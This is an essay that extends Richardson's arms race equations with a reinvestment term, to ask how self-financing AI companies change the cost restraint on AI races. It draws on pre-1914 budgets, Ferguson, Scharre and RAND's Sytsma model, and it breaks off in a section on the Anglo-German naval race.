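# Self-financing AI development and the cost restraint in arms race models

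## Richardson's equations and the term for the cost of arming

The Richardson arms race model is a pair of equations that describe how two hostile powers arm in response to each other. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson developed it in the first half of the twentieth century, and it is still the usual starting point for mathematical work on arms races. One of its terms represents the effect of cost, which Richardson called fatigue. The more weapons a side already has, the more the expense burdens it and the more slowly it adds to them.

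The assumption that cost restrains arming is easy to accept for weapons. A battleship earns no income, and its owner pays for the steel, crew and coal with taxes that could have bought something else, a choice economists call guns versus butter. The assumption fits artificial intelligence less well. People speak of AI races between companies and between the United States and China, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of the systems they build, and the income helps to pay for the next ones. If building more brings in more money to build with, Richardson's cost term may be too strong for AI, or may even have the wrong sign. Judging that requires knowing what the term does in his equations and what he meant by it.

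### The two equations

Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker who began to put the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. His contemporaries respected him mainly for his work on weather prediction. As Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, recounts, his two big books on conflict found a publisher only seven years after his death. One of them, *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), brought the arms race model to a wide readership:

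dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first side's armament, y is the second side's, and t is time. The rate at which the first side's armament changes, for example in units per year, is dx/dt. It is the sum of three terms. The first, ky, is the response to the rival, where k is the reaction coefficient. If k is 0.2 per year, each unit the rival has leads the first side to add 0.2 units a year. The second is −ax, where a is the fatigue coefficient. If a is 0.3 per year, each unit the first side already has reduces its build-up by 0.3 units a year. The third, g, is the grievance term, which covers arming that would happen whatever the level of either side's armament. It can be negative, when a side is content with things as they are. In the second equation, l, b and h are the second side's reaction coefficient, fatigue coefficient and grievance term.

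The fatigue term in these equations shrinks existing armaments as well as discouraging new purchases. Without a rival or a grievance, the equation reduces to dx/dt = −ax, and armaments decline toward zero. If a is 0.3 per year, they halve in a little over two years.

At a resting point neither side's armament changes, so both rates are zero:

ax = ky + g

by = lx + h

Substituting y = (lx + h)/b into the first line and collecting the terms in x gives the level at which the first side rests. The same steps give the second side's level:

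x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

Whether the two sides settle down or keep arming depends mainly on the sign of ab − kl. Suppose the first side acquires one unit more than its resting level. The second side will adjust by adding l/b units, and the first will respond to that increase by adding (k/a) × (l/b) units. Each round of responses therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. If ab exceeds kl, this multiplier is below one, so the increases shrink and both sides settle down. If kl exceeds ab, the increases grow and the armaments run away. A lecture text, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, derives the same condition formally. Departures from the resting point grow or decay at rates λ that solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are always real, and both are negative exactly when ab > kl, in which case every departure dies away.

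An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the outcome depends on the fatigue coefficient, a. If two identical sides have reaction coefficients of 0.2 and grievance terms of 1, each side's armaments settle at 1/(a − 0.2), provided a is above 0.2. That is about 3 units when a is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.3, and 100 when it is 0.21. When a is 0.15, armaments never settle and eventually grow by about 5 percent a year, doubling every 14 years. A race can therefore grow without limit once fatigue falls below the reaction coefficient, even if some fatigue remains, and well before that point small losses of fatigue lead to much larger arsenals. The same arithmetic would apply to any revenue that offsets part of the cost of building.

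Two contented powers can still end up in a runaway arms race. When kl exceeds ab and both grievance terms are negative, the equilibrium lies at positive levels of arms but is unstable, so the powers will race if they start far enough above it. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g and h) is really defensiveness (k and l).

Researchers still use Richardson's equations with the cost term. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a contest between AI attack and defense, places its own equations in Richardson's family, and describes armament in Richardson's model as "damped by its own cost". Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, read the condition ab > kl as "economic self-restraint" outweighing "mutual fear". They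 add that stability also depends on how quickly each side responds to its own and the other's armaments, since intelligence work, parliamentary debate and building factories take time. A long enough delay destroys stability even when ab exceeds kl, and armament levels swing back and forth instead of settling.

For two identical sides, their formula for the longest safe delay reduces to π/(2(a + k)). With k at 0.2 and a at 0.3, the limit is about 3.1 years. Raising a to 0.5 shortens it to 2.2 years. Strong fatigue therefore calms a race only if it acts promptly, and even a large cost is a weak restraint if it arrives years after the decision to build.

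### What the fatigue coefficient could mean

Richardson said little about how to measure the coefficient *a*, and Smith lists three things that it could represent.

One is Richardson's own reading: spending exhausts a country, and exhaustion holds back further arming.

The coefficient a can also measure the speed at which a side moves toward a target. If a navy wants a certain number of ships and closes a fixed fraction a of the gap every year, its fleet x grows by a × (target − x), which includes the term −ax. If the target is (ky + g)/a, which rises with the rival's fleet y, the result is exactly Richardson's equation. The navy's growth then slows because it is approaching the fleet it wants, even if it has plenty of money.

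Smith's remaining interpretation of a is bureaucratic inertia. In yearly steps, the equation sets next year's level at (1 − a) times this year's, plus the grievance and the response to the rival. So 1 − a is the share of this year's level that carries over, and a small a might describe a ministry that mostly repeats last year's budget.

The equation is the same in all three cases, but only exhaustion is a claim about cost. A rich, untroubled country could have a large a because it reaches its targets quickly. Similarly, even if revenue removed the financial strain of building, an AI company might still slow down as its capacity approached what it could use. We therefore can't conclude from a slowdown alone that cost caused it.

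Richardson also considered a model in which each side reacts to the gap between the rival's armament y and its own armament x, K(y − x), instead of to the rival's armament alone. This changes the coefficient on the side's own arms from a to a + K. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that a pair of such equations is always stable. Richardson concluded that the model could not be an adequate description, since arms races do occur, but he still thought that rivalry of this kind had some effect. If he was right, a coefficient on x estimated from data will reflect both the cost of arming and the reassurance of being ahead.

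Even when a and b are read as cost terms, they can mean either the expense of arming or the objection to that expense. In the account of the lecture text, they stand for the "fatigue and expense of keeping up defenses". But Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, called them measures of "the objection to the cost of rearmament", and introduced them by remarking that there is a good deal of grumbling about what rearmament costs. Taxpayers usually object to the expense of warships, but an investor who expects to get the money back with a profit may not object at all to an equally large expense.

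It is not yet clear from the data which reading is right. Richardson's own fit, to European defense budgets for 1909–13, gave him only the difference k − a, so he never measured fatigue separately from reaction. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical literature find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like an exception for the years 1962–97, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Smith also points out that two powers whose arms grow exponentially may be driven entirely from within, with no reaction to each other. This makes an AI race hard to identify, because companies would produce the same curve whether they built out of fear or because it was profitable.

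Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, called Richardson's treatment of cost and supply limits simplistic and considered Caspary's 1967 nonlinear model the most convincing departure from it. Later statistical studies mostly used simpler cost constraints than Caspary's, largely because his model was hard to estimate.

Given these limits, the equations are more useful for keeping track of what pushes a race forward and what holds it back than for forecasting one. Richardson himself called the treatment a caricature and said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

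### Bankruptcy or war?

When kl exceeds ab, x and y grow without limit, which Richardson took to mean war. In *Arms and Insecurity* he answered Professor Piaggio, who had objected that if the cost of armaments goes to infinity, the natural interpretation is that somebody goes bankrupt.

Richardson replied that he knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted. He argued that mutual threats strain diplomatic relations so much that people feel the outbreak of war as a relief, so the fighting presumably starts long before the money runs out. He also said that x stood for threats minus cooperation, not money, and that military spending was only an imperfect measure of it.

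The historical reply is fair, although Richardson died in 1953, almost four decades before the Soviet collapse, which many people would now cite as a counterexample. The reply about threat creates more trouble for him than it saves. If x is threat rather than expenditure, an infinite x no longer implies infinite spending, and Piaggio's objection no longer applies. But threatening people costs little, so it is hard to see why a side's own x should restrain it. The term −ax makes sense as a cost only if x is something that somebody has to pay for.

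Piaggio had identified a real gap in the equations, which leave out national income. Fatigue grows in proportion to armament, but so does the response to the rival, and if the response is the stronger of the two, it stays stronger at every level. The equations therefore allow a country to spend more than it produces, which no country could do. Economists have usually dealt with this by adding income as an extra variable, Smith notes, while the peace researcher Håkan Wiberg assumed a fixed amount of available resources. A fixed amount acts as a ceiling, which has little effect until a side comes near it and then a large one. A race under a ceiling can look entirely unrestrained for years, whereas fatigue slows a race from the start. Both are forms of cost restraint, meaning any effect by which the cost of what a side has already built slows what it builds next.

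### From states to companies

The usual measure of what arms cost a state is the defense burden, which is military spending as a share of GDP. The share is more informative than the total because a country whose military budget and economy both double carries the same burden as before.

Companies need other measures, such as capital expenditure and free cash flow. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. A company that brings in $100 billion in cash from its operations in a year and spends $70 billion on data centers has a free cash flow of $30 billion. If it spends $120 billion instead, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Outsiders start to have a say in how fast a company builds at roughly the point where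 its free cash flow turns negative.

Self-financing means paying for new capability out of the revenue that existing capability earns, which is narrower than having enough money. An AI company that buys chips with the fees customers pay for its models is self-financing to that extent. A search company that builds data centers out of its advertising profits is not, and neither is a start-up spending its investors' money. All three may build at the same speed, but a fall in demand for AI could stop the first, trouble in the advertising business could stop the second, and a change of mind among investors could stop the third.

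Here x is a stock of capability, meaning what a side can do with the chips, data centers and trained models it has at a given moment. Bellany (1975), in *The Richardson theory of 'arms races'*, points out that Richardson seems to have framed the model initially in terms of stocks, linking the rate at which a state acquires arms to the arms that it and its opponent already hold. He tested it on yearly budgets, which are flows, but a stock is the more natural choice for AI. Capex is part of what adds to x each year, and some of it only replaces equipment that has worn out or fallen behind. Spending is also an imperfect guide to x. As Smith says of military budgets, expenditure is an input, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money, as AI companies surely do too.

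### Ferguson's claim

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper dated June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He argues that neither is regulated in any meaningful sense, "so that the only constraints are financial and physical".

The word "only" is too strong, as the longer list of nine constraints in Ferguson's own paper shows. One is financial, and five are physical: computing power for running the models, chip factories, lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), electricity, and the engineers and electricians to build it all. The others are a possible shortage of training data, a possible loss of the models' ability to keep learning, and a public backlash. The backlash is neither financial nor physical, yet Ferguson cites a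 count of at least 48 data center projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. China's shortage of advanced chips is also partly a legal constraint, since American export controls helped to create it.

The financial item is closest to Richardson's fatigue. Ferguson supposes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will put between $4 trillion and $9 trillion into capex over five years, with a rising share coming from the bond market instead of free cash flow. At the upper figure, a 10 percent return would require $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation. He puts the revenue needed for that at $2.7 trillion, which he considers very ambitious. He fears that capex will outrun revenue by too much and the boom will burst. This limit is a ceiling, and its height is hard to know because it depends on what lenders believe about future sales.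 Richardson's fatigue, by contrast, would already be slowing these companies down, a little more with each data center they finish.

The claim can still be tested without the word "only". If regulation does little to slow the builders, the speed of both races should depend mostly on what the builders can pay for and what their suppliers can deliver.

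## What changes in the equations when capability earns revenue

Richardson's equations have no term for capability that earns money. The simplest way to add one is to let each side spend part of its revenue on more capability:

dx/dt = ky − ax + rx + g = ky − (a − r)x + g

dy/dt = lx − by + sy + h = lx − (b − s)y + h

Here r is the first side's reinvestment rate, which is the amount of new capability it buys each year from revenue per unit it already has, and s is the same rate for the second side. Suppose a unit of capability costs $100 million and earns $50 million a year after running costs, and the owner spends 60 percent of those earnings on more capability. Each unit then pays for 0.3 new units a year, so r is 0.3. If the price of capability halves and earnings stay the same, r doubles. If competition lowers the price of AI services, r falls.

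Only self-financing belongs in r. A steady yearly sum from another business or from investors belongs in g.

This illustrative extension of Richardson's model treats r as a constant, although no company's revenue is constant. The numbers in the examples are invented.

### When the two sides still settle

The resting level has the same form as before, with a − r in place of a and b − s in place of b:

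x₀ = [(b − s)g + kh] / [(a − r)(b − s) − kl]

To see whether the two sides return to it, let u and v be their distances from their resting levels. Subtracting the resting-point equations from the full ones leaves

du/dt = −(a − r)u + kv

dv/dt = lu − (b − s)v

and these distances grow or shrink at rates λ that solve

λ² + [(a − r) + (b − s)]λ + (a − r)(b − s) − kl = 0

Both solutions are real. They add up to −[(a − r) + (b − s)] and multiply to (a − r)(b − s) − kl, so both are negative only if

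(a − r) + (b − s) > 0 and (a − r)(b − s) > kl

Richardson could ignore the condition on the sum because his a and b were positive. Once the equations include revenue, ignoring that condition gives wrong answers. Take two identical sides with fatigue of 0.2, a reaction coefficient of 0.15 and a reinvestment rate of 0.4. Subtracting reinvestment from fatigue gives −0.2 for each side. They pass the test on the product, since (−0.2) × (−0.2) is 0.04 and kl is 0.0225, yet both end up growing by 35 percent a year.

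As long as each side reacts to the other at all, the two conditions together require both a − r and b − s to be positive. So if revenue exceeds fatigue on one side, the two sides can't settle into a stable equilibrium, however heavy the burden on the other.

A symmetric example shows the effect of r. Both sides have a fatigue coefficient of 0.20, a reaction coefficient of 0.15 and a grievance term of 1, so if the rivals settle, they settle at 1/(0.05 − r). A builder with no rival settles at 1/(0.20 − r).

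| Reinvestment rate r | Two rivals | One builder with no rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | settle at 20 units each | settles at 5 units |
| 0.04 | settle at 100 units each | settles at about 6 units |
| 0.06 | never settle; growth slows toward 1% a year | settles at about 7 units |
| 0.30 | never settle; growth approaches 25% a year, doubling every 2.8 years | never settles; growth approaches 10% a year |

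A reinvestment rate of 0.04 offsets only a fifth of the fatigue, but it makes the resting level five times as high.

For values of r between 0.05 and 0.20, the two rivals keep growing without limit because they react to each other, although either would stop if it were alone. An agreement to stop reacting would end the buildup if both sides kept to it. Above 0.20, the same agreement would only slow growth. At r = 0.30, it would cut growth from 25 percent a year to 10 percent.

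Over a decade, though, whether rivals eventually settle makes only a modest difference. Rivals that start at 20 units each reach about 28 after ten years if r is 0.04, which lets them settle eventually, and about 33 if r is 0.06, which does not. If r is 0.30, they each reach about 288.

The two sides need not be alike. Suppose the first reinvests at 0.30 while the second sells nothing and pays for everything out of taxes. Both still grow without limit, at about 16 percent a year, with the second side at roughly 41 percent of the first side's level. The second country's taxpayers are then competing with a rival whose customers fund its growth, and their spending raises the rival's growth rate to that 16 percent from the 10 percent it would manage alone.

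### Growth that looks like rivalry

When two similar sides grow in parallel, their growth rate can be used to find only the combination k + r − a. Suppose two AI companies each grow by 25 percent a year. The example gives that rate with k at 0.15 and r at 0.30. It gives the same rate with k at zero and r at 0.45, where neither company responds to the other, and with r at zero and k at 0.45, a pure arms race to which revenue contributes nothing. Richardson's fit to the budgets of 1909–13 could not separate k from a, and revenue adds a third unknown.

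Researchers studying ordinary arms races already faced this identification problem, but the internal cause was usually rather vague, such as the influence of a military-industrial complex. Revenue is a much more obvious candidate. Smith adds that both countries may be responding to a third. Two American AI companies could likewise grow in step because both are responding to a Chinese one, or because both are benefiting from the same boom in demand.

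If investors value a company at a multiple of its revenue and buy new shares accordingly, the capital they supply will grow roughly in proportion to x. In the data this would look exactly like a higher r, but investors could stop supplying it for reasons unrelated to customers.

More data would be of limited help. Rattinger points out that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a fit is statistically significant only if it accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation. Yearly figures for the AI boom since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 provide fewer than six observations. Quarterly accounts provide more, but most of each quarter's capacity carries over from the quarter before, so the observations aren't independent.

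A sudden setback to one side would be more informative than years of parallel growth. Suppose both companies have 100 units and the rival loses half its capacity, perhaps because it can no longer buy chips. With k at 0.15 and r at 0.30, and ignoring the grievance term, the unharmed company's growth drops from 25 percent to 17.5 percent. If k is zero, its growth doesn't change. Real cases would be messier, because the rival's customers would probably move to the unharmed company and raise its r just as its reason to race weakened.

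### Is military spending on AI large enough for an arms race?

The defense analyst Paul Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for AI based on military budgets. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more nations at once. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 20 to 25 percent. Scharre contrasts this with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

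The comparison is a little unfair, since 0.7 percent is AI's share of a budget and Wallace's thresholds are growth rates for total military spending. At that share, doubling AI spending in a year adds only 0.7 percentage points to the budget's growth. By that standard, hardly any new technology could start an arms race until it became a large part of what armies buy.

Scharre held to his view in a December 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast 80,000 Hours. He put AI at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and said the military with the better organizational culture would win an "adoption competition". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes arms race dynamics as "already observable", but it is referring to the testing and spread of AI on battlefields, and it gives no spending figures to compare with his.

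The sums have since grown, and the claim that they are too small is harder to defend than it was in 2021. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. That would equal nearly 5 percent of the president's defense request for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts at about $1.07 trillion. Not all of the $50 billion is for AI, and it may not recur, because Hegseth wants it through budget reconciliation, a special procedure in Congress.

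The outcome without the extra money matters more for the cost term. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the Pentagon would in that case make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems". Drones would displace other weapons, and total military spending might not rise. A military drone has no customers, so its r is zero and Richardson's fatigue applies to it as usual.

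Private investment is far larger, but Scharre argues that adding it would only weaken the case for calling this an arms race, because most of it does not go into weapons. Wallace's definition supports him because it excludes growth from domestic causes outside the rivalry. Reinvested revenue is such a cause. In the example with r at 0.30, 10 of the 25 percentage points of growth would occur without any rival, so at most 15 could count as arms race growth.

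Scharre is probably right about the word, but his article also contains the best reason not to set civilian AI aside. He expects the more consequential long-run advantages to come from non-military uses, and he compares AI with industrialization. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person while Russia's rose by 7 percent, and military power followed. If commercial capability turns into national power in this way, governments have reason to react to each other's data centers even when those centers have no military use, and such a reaction is all the equations require.

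### Obsolescence and lost customers

Part of the fatigue coefficient a would remain however much revenue came in, because even a company that can easily pay for its equipment has to replace it. The term −(a − r)x omits this, since a large enough r cancels fatigue altogether.

It helps to split a into the financial strain of building and the rate at which capability wears out or falls behind. Revenue can remove the strain, but it can't stop capability from losing value and can only pay to replace what is lost. The economist Tobias Sytsma, of the research organization RAND, cites 15 percent a year as the standard assumption for the obsolescence of research and development capital (*Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026). At that rate, a company with 100 units must buy 15 a year to stay at 100, and if it buys 25 it grows by only 10. If its revenue stopped and nobody else paid for replacements,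 its capability would halve in less than five years.

Obsolescence should enter the equations only once. If x counts calculations per second, an old chip is worth as much as it ever was, and its age shows up in r as a lower rental price. If x counts capability that customers will still pay for, the same aging belongs in a. (How long a chip stays useful also matters for the cloud companies' reported profits.)

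Competition for customers is harder to fit in, because it ties r to the rival. When a rival brings out a better model, some customers leave and the company's revenue per unit of capability falls. Call m the amount of building that each unit of the rival's capability costs the company in lost revenue. The company's equation becomes

dx/dt = (k − m)y − (a − r)x + g

A company that is losing customers to a rival has a commercial reason to match it, in addition to any fear it already had, so k should rise. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, presents profit as the motive of AI innovation, and revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. A company can gain market share only by taking it from others, so even one that cares only about profit may react strongly to its competitors.

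But the company loses the revenue from customers who leave, which is what −m represents. If investors will cover the shortfall, the company acts on the stronger motive and builds more when its rival does. Otherwise, it may have to build less.

The result can be very different from an arms race. In the earlier example with r at 0.30, but without the grievance terms, one company starts with 110 units and the other with 100. If m is zero, they are almost level after 20 years. If m is 0.20, more than the reaction coefficient of 0.15, the leader has about 386 units by then and the laggard about 185. After 30 years the laggard has almost nothing left. It dropped out because it could no longer pay, so bankruptcy, Piaggio's answer to Richardson, fits this case better than war.

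### Ceilings, growth models and increasing returns

William Caspary's 1967 article in International Studies Quarterly, *Richardson's Model of Arms Races*, criticized Richardson's cost term and proposed an alternative with a ceiling on the resources a country can devote to arms. In his model, a country near the ceiling can hardly add arms, however threatened it feels.

A ceiling describes self-financed building better than fatigue, because revenue can offset a cost that rises in proportion to capability but can't buy electricity or chips that don't exist. A simple version, not Caspary's own, multiplies growth by 1 − x/C, where x is a rival's capability and C is the ceiling. With C at 1,000 units, rivals who would otherwise grow by 25 percent a year grow by 22.5 percent when they each have 100 units, 12.5 percent at 500 and 2.5 percent at 900. Doubling the ceiling to 2,000 delays the slowdown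 by only one doubling time, or 2.8 years.

Caspary's own version is hard to estimate because, as Rattinger explains, no transformation of the variables makes it linear. Researchers have to start with guesses for the coefficients and use a computer to improve them step by step.

*Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race* (Metz and Viorel, 2020) adds an arms race to the Solow–Swan model, the standard account of how an economy grows by saving and investing. Each country spends on its military in proportion to how insecure it feels, and the spending uses up capital that its economy needs to grow. The country with the better technology grows faster and feels safer, so it can spend a smaller share on arms, while the weaker country feels less safe and has to spend a larger share.

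In the paper's numerical example, one country's technology is 1.2 times as productive as the other's, and it ends up with 2.2 times as much capital per worker. The paper attributes the difference between those two ratios to the arms race, which overstates the race's effect. With military spending set to zero, the same equations give a capital ratio of about 1.3, because better technology makes saving more productive. The arms race accounts for the increase from about 1.3 to 2.2, which is still most of the gap.

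These results depend on military spending reducing economic growth. An AI company's data centers are productive capital, so if they earn more than they cost, the effect of spending on growth changes from negative to positive, and the side that builds more also grows more. The weaker side would still fall behind, but the reason would be that it builds too little.

Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, come closest to the AI case. They argued that modern weapons depend more and more on electronics, computers and software, whose production has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Software is the clearest example, since it is expensive to write and almost free to copy. They proposed replacing Richardson's model because it assumes constant or diminishing returns.

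With increasing returns, a race can have several stable equilibria, some better for both sides than others, and an arms control agreement might move the rivals from a high one to a low one. Both sides would then tend to stay at the lower level. This is more hopeful than a runaway race, because the agreement would not have to hold back a constant pressure to build. Smith draws a less hopeful implication from the same work. Increasing returns strengthen whoever already dominates a technology, which gives weaker parties a reason to fight by other means, such as terrorism.

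Increasing returns and self-financing are different. A navy's tenth ship could cost less than its first and still earn nothing, while an AI company could earn well from data centers that never get cheaper to build. If a company had both, its r would rise as it grew.

### RAND's model of a lead that pays for itself

Sytsma puts reinvested income at the center of a model of competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. He asks when an early lead becomes what he calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, their hardware and sometimes their other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity.

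A gap between a leader and a follower normally shrinks as knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. But it can persist if a gap in one area widens gaps in others. Better AI leads to wider deployment, which produces experience that improves the AI. Better AI and wider deployment also raise income, which pays for hardware.

The reinvestment loop matters most when hardware limits deployment. Write Q for the quality gap and H for the hardware gap, and let p and w be the rates at which they fade by themselves. If other capital adjusts quickly, Sytsma's equations reduce to

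dQ/dt = −pQ + βH

dH/dt = μQ − (w − μ)H

where β is the rate at which running more AI improves it, and μ is the rate at which an income lead turns into a hardware lead. In the second line μ offsets the fading of the hardware gap just as r offsets fatigue in a − r. The lead grows without limit if

βμ > p(w − μ)

and also, whatever β is, if μ exceeds p + w. When hardware is plentiful, the lead can instead grow through deployment and learning alone. That happens if β times the rate at which better AI widens deployment exceeds the product of the fading rates for quality and deployment. Neither route requires AI that improves itself.

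In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, both fading rates are 0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. The left side of the condition is then 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead slowly fades. Raising μ to 0.065 would make the lead grow instead.

But a μ of 0.065 represents a lot of investment. Sytsma's range for μ, 0.003 to 0.1, corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure. He bases the bottom of the range on worldwide cloud spending of about $410 billion a year in late 2025. With μ at 0.003, the hardware lead in this scenario would fade even if β were 1, the highest value he considers. The loop can occur in his model, but at those fading rates it requires far more investment than the world was making in 2025.

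He then ran 4,000 simulations with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In 2,024 runs, about half of the total, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

These shares reflect the chosen ranges more than the world. Sytsma varied the coefficient that governs the quality gap from −0.30, where the gap fades quickly, to 0.50, where better AI speeds up its own improvement. Every value above zero produces a growing lead, and with equal weight on every value, about five draws in eight will be above zero, so the range itself makes growing leads the majority.

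Of the 2,024 extreme cases, 1,942 had such a self-improvement effect. Of the other 82, the reinvestment loop accounted for 80, and deployment and learning without a hardware limit accounted for 2. Reinvestment probably also helped in many of the 1,942, but Sytsma did not break those down. Roughly 1,500 runs should have had no self-improvement, so only about one in eighteen of those ended in an extreme gap. On these assumptions, reinvested income can make a lead last, but it rarely makes the lead overwhelming within 20 years.

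Leads that rest on reinvestment are also easier to stop than those that rest on self-improvement. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, that starts when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented the 100-fold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 6.2 percent of the cases with it. An outsider can interrupt reinvestment that depends on factories and data centers, at least before the gap is very large.

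Sytsma lists many limits, including his assumptions that AI can replace human labor perfectly and stays under control, that saving rates are fixed, and that coefficients never change. He notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but remain finite instead of growing forever.

His treatment of income is the bigger simplification for the question of who pays. The model turns a lead in income into hardware at a fixed rate, leaving out lenders who might refuse and markets that might become saturated. Because it follows only the gap between the blocs, any cost or shortage that slows both equally has no effect on the result. If both ran short of electricity and stopped building, for example, the gap would not change.

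## Europe before 1914 and the Soviet Union: two arms races under financial strain

Past arms races produced hardly any revenue to offset fatigue, so if cost restrains arming as Richardson supposed, it should have done so in them. The races involving Germany before the First World War and the Soviet Union in the Cold War are a good test because both countries had obvious trouble paying.

### Richardson's four points

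Richardson set France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary and used their defense budgets, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

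He assumed that the two alliances had the same reaction coefficient and the same fatigue coefficient, so k = l and a = b. Adding his two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains that Richardson counted x and y as budgets minus a constant allowance for each alliance's exports to the other. If the equations hold, a graph of yearly growth against total spending should be a straight line with slope k − a. The allowance shifts this line without changing its slope.

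The five annual budgets from 1909 to 1913 give four points, each pairing the increase from one year to the next with the average of the two years' totals. The increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million, and the corresponding averages were £202.0 million, £209.9 million, £226.8 million and £263.9 million. The best straight line through these points has a slope of about 0.73 a year, reaches zero growth at about £195 million, and accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in growth. The excess over £195 million at least doubled every year, from about £4 million in 1909 to 10, 20, 44 and then 94 million in 1913.

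But the slope gives only the difference k − a, so the data are compatible with cost having no effect or a very large one. A k of 0.73 with no fatigue produces this line, and so does a k of 1.73 with a fatigue coefficient of 1, which would mean that every £1 million of existing spending reduced the build-up by £1 million a year.

The figures give weak evidence about spending ceilings. If the four powers had been close to the most they could pay, growth in the last interval should have fallen below the line. The line predicts an increase of £50.4 million, and the actual increase was £50.3 million.

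Adding up the alliances' spending also hides how differently they behaved. French and Russian spending together rose by £4.1 million, £8.4 million, £17.2 million and £21.7 million. German and Austro-Hungarian spending rose by £1.5 million, £1.7 million, £6.6 million and then £28.6 million, almost all of it German. Fitting Richardson's two equations separately by least squares gives close fits but implausible coefficients. Fatigue is about −0.9 a year for France and Russia and −1.4 for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and both reaction coefficients are also negative. Taken literally, the fatigue estimates mean that each alliance's spending financed its own growth, as if a reinvestment rate had far exceeded fatigue, but these armies were funded by taxes. The estimates are implausible because four points are too few to fit three coefficients when the budgets rise more or less together.

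Richardson took the £195 million as the defense spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I". In an unstable system of this kind, starting slightly below the balance point leads to disarmament, so a cut of about 2.5 percent in 1909 would have led all four powers to disarm. Four data points are weak support for such a strong conclusion. The table also omits Britain, so the fit leaves out the naval race, where the financial strain is easiest to see.

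### Who would pay for the battleships?

Germany's Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 aimed at a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Their architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, hoped this fleet would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. From 1906 both countries were building dreadnoughts, a new type of capital ship that the Royal Navy had introduced. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) reports that Germany planned three large ships a year under its 1906 bill and four a year under its 1908 bill.

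Arms were becoming more expensive for every country in the race. Peden (2007) argues in *Arms, Economics and British Strategy* that the cost of new weapons, including dreadnoughts, tended to rise faster than British national income, so strategy had to adapt.

Britain first responded by raising taxes. The "People's Budget" of 1909 increased the income tax, added a further tax on the highest incomes and proposed taxes on land, to pay for old-age pensions and ships. The House of Lords rejected the budget, which caused a constitutional crisis and an election, but passed it in 1910. Bönker reads the episode as a sign that Britain could raise whatever money it needed to stay ahead. In Richardson's terms, the expense was large and met strong objections, but those objections did not prevail.

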